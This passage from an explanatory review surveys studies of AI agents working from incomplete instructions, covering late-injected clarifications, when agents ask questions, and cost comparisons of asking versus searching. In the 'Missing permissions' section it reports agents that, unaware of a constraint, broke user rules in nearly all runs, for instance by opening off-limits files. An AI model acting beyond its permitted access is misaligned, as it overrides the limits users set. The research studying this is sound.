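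In one of the paper's examples, a user wants some data in a format suitable for spreadsheets but doesn't say which. All three models chose JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, when the user wanted CSV. Agents told this at the 10 per cent mark used the right format. At 50 per cent, two of the three had already built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions, and at 90 per cent all three had finished in the wrong format. Finding and fetching the data must be much the same for either format, so an agent that did this first and chose the format last could have been told the answer halfway through and lost little work.

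Even so, the results suggest that few steps suit every possible goal when the goal is missing. The MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so an answer that came 30 per cent of the way through a run arrived after one to six actions. If those actions had suited every possible goal, the answer should have kept nearly all its value, but it lost most of it. This is evidence only about the steps the agents chose, and other available steps may have suited more goals.

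The researchers also counted wasted work, meaning actions before the message that don't appear in a run with the full instruction. On TheAgentCompany, there was no waste in the first tenth of the run, when agents were opening a browser and finding the right page, but it reached 22 per cent by the 90 per cent mark. On MCP-Atlas, waste rose from 38 to 53 per cent. The proportion of actions that weren't wasted is only a rough guide to how many steps were shared by every reading of the request. Listing the tables in a database is useful under any reading, but it counts as waste if the informed agent didn't need to do it. A lucky guess counts as useful work.

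In TheAgentCompany, the early steps seem to have been shared across possible goals, but the tasks were too hard to show whether this preserved the value of an answer. Agents succeeded on only 20 per cent of the tasks with missing goals even when they had the full instruction, and on between 8 and 12 per cent whenever the missing information was injected partway through.

A further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tested when models ask questions if they have a tool for doing so. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three. The prompt told the models that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the question tool to get it, so they probably asked more than they would have in ordinary use.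 GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded less often, in 3 per cent of its sessions compared with 11 per cent.

### Missing permissions

In *AM-Bench*, from October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues tested five newer models on 48 tasks, each with one complete instruction and six incomplete ones. They paired every model with each of four *harnesses*, the programs that feed a model its context and carry out its tool calls. They ran each combination of model, harness and instruction three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the user's rules, including rules that the instruction no longer mentioned.

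| What the instruction left out | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, including inputs | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Here a constraint is a limit on what the agent may do, such as which files it may open, rather than a threshold or a period as in *LHAW*. When agents weren't told the constraint, they finished as many tasks as before but broke the rules in nearly all of them. No agent can knowingly follow a rule it hasn't been told about, so the zero is partly a result of the scoring. It still shows why a missing permission is more dangerous than a missing goal. An agent without a goal often stops, but an agent that doesn't know a file is off limits sees opening it as a harmless early step. The step looks good under every candidate reward the agent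 considers, because the one that forbids it isn't on the list.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang, Li and their co-authors replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the same agent's average result under the full instruction. This raised success by 24 points when the goal was missing, by 10 when context was missing, and by only 3 when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about limits that nobody had mentioned. Agents asked in 9 to 11 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions under three of the harnesses (the software around the model) and in 27 per cent under the fourth. The rate varied less between models, so a developer who wants an agent to ask more can start with the harness. Huang, Li and their co-authors advise developers to let the agent ask about a specific gap before any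 tool call that depends on it.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies agents that write long research reports. It sorts their responses to incomplete requests by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and continues, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. A user who reads a stated assumption can correct it, as guess and correct requires. That strategy also requires an agent that can change course. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts agents with new requests in the middle of long web tasks and finds that changing course is still hard for powerful models.

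### Comparing the strategies directly

None of these tests compares asking first, doing the shared work first, and guessing. The machine-configuration experiment came close, but its robot was a planner with a list of candidate rewards, not a language model.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, compare asking with carrying on. They stop an agent at some point in its work and run it forward several times from there, in some runs after it has asked a particular question and in others without it. The difference in average results is what they call the question's *residual query value*:

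$$g_\pi(h,z) = Q^\pi(h,z) - V^\pi(h).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $z$ is what the question is about, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. $Q^\pi$ is the average result if the agent asks now, and $V^\pi$ is the average result if it continues without asking now but may still ask later. As with the value of information, a question whose answer changes nothing is worth zero.

They used these measured differences to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, together with a controller that decides when to ask. This combination had the highest average score in all ten test settings, and it beat the next best method by 13 points on a travel-planning test. The measurement is close to a comparison of strategies, because both branches start from the same state and serve the same user. But the branch that carries on does whatever the agent would normally do and isn't limited to shared steps.

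Unlike CLEAT, Wang and colleagues' study of when agents should search or ask gives agents some work that doesn't need the missing detail. One rule has agents ask as soon as possible and do this work while they wait. Another has them do the work first, then search the records once, and ask only if the search fails. In simulation, when the person was always available, the first rule cost 6 per cent more on average than the best possible plan, and the second cost 56 per cent more. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, the first rule cost 60 per cent more than the best plan, partly because agents following it never search.

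The rules were also tested with real agents built on the model gpt-6.1-sol. Each of four agents had to choose a supplier without at first knowing the longest acceptable delivery time. They could extract the quotes and work out the costs before they learned this limit. The table gives the average total cost of delay, searches, questions and answers over ten sets of four tasks.

| Person available | Cost of a search | Ask at once, work meanwhile | Work first, search once, then ask |
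|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

These results support the earlier advice to send the question at once and do the shared work while waiting, when the person answers promptly. The gap comes partly from the late question and partly from the searches, which succeeded less than a quarter of the time. When the person is rarely there, the two rules perform about equally well.

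The agents extracted every quote and calculated every cost correctly, but they had an easier job than Omar's agent does. The researchers had already marked which work didn't depend on the missing detail, and no agent could act on a guess.

Adding one condition to the forced-injection experiment would complete the comparison. Researchers would tell the agent at the start that a named detail was missing and would be supplied later, and would instruct it to take only steps that suit every possible answer until then. If the commitment model is right, success in that condition should stay level as the answer is delayed, as long as the agent still has such steps to take. Once they run out, the agent would lose time waiting but would have nothing to undo.
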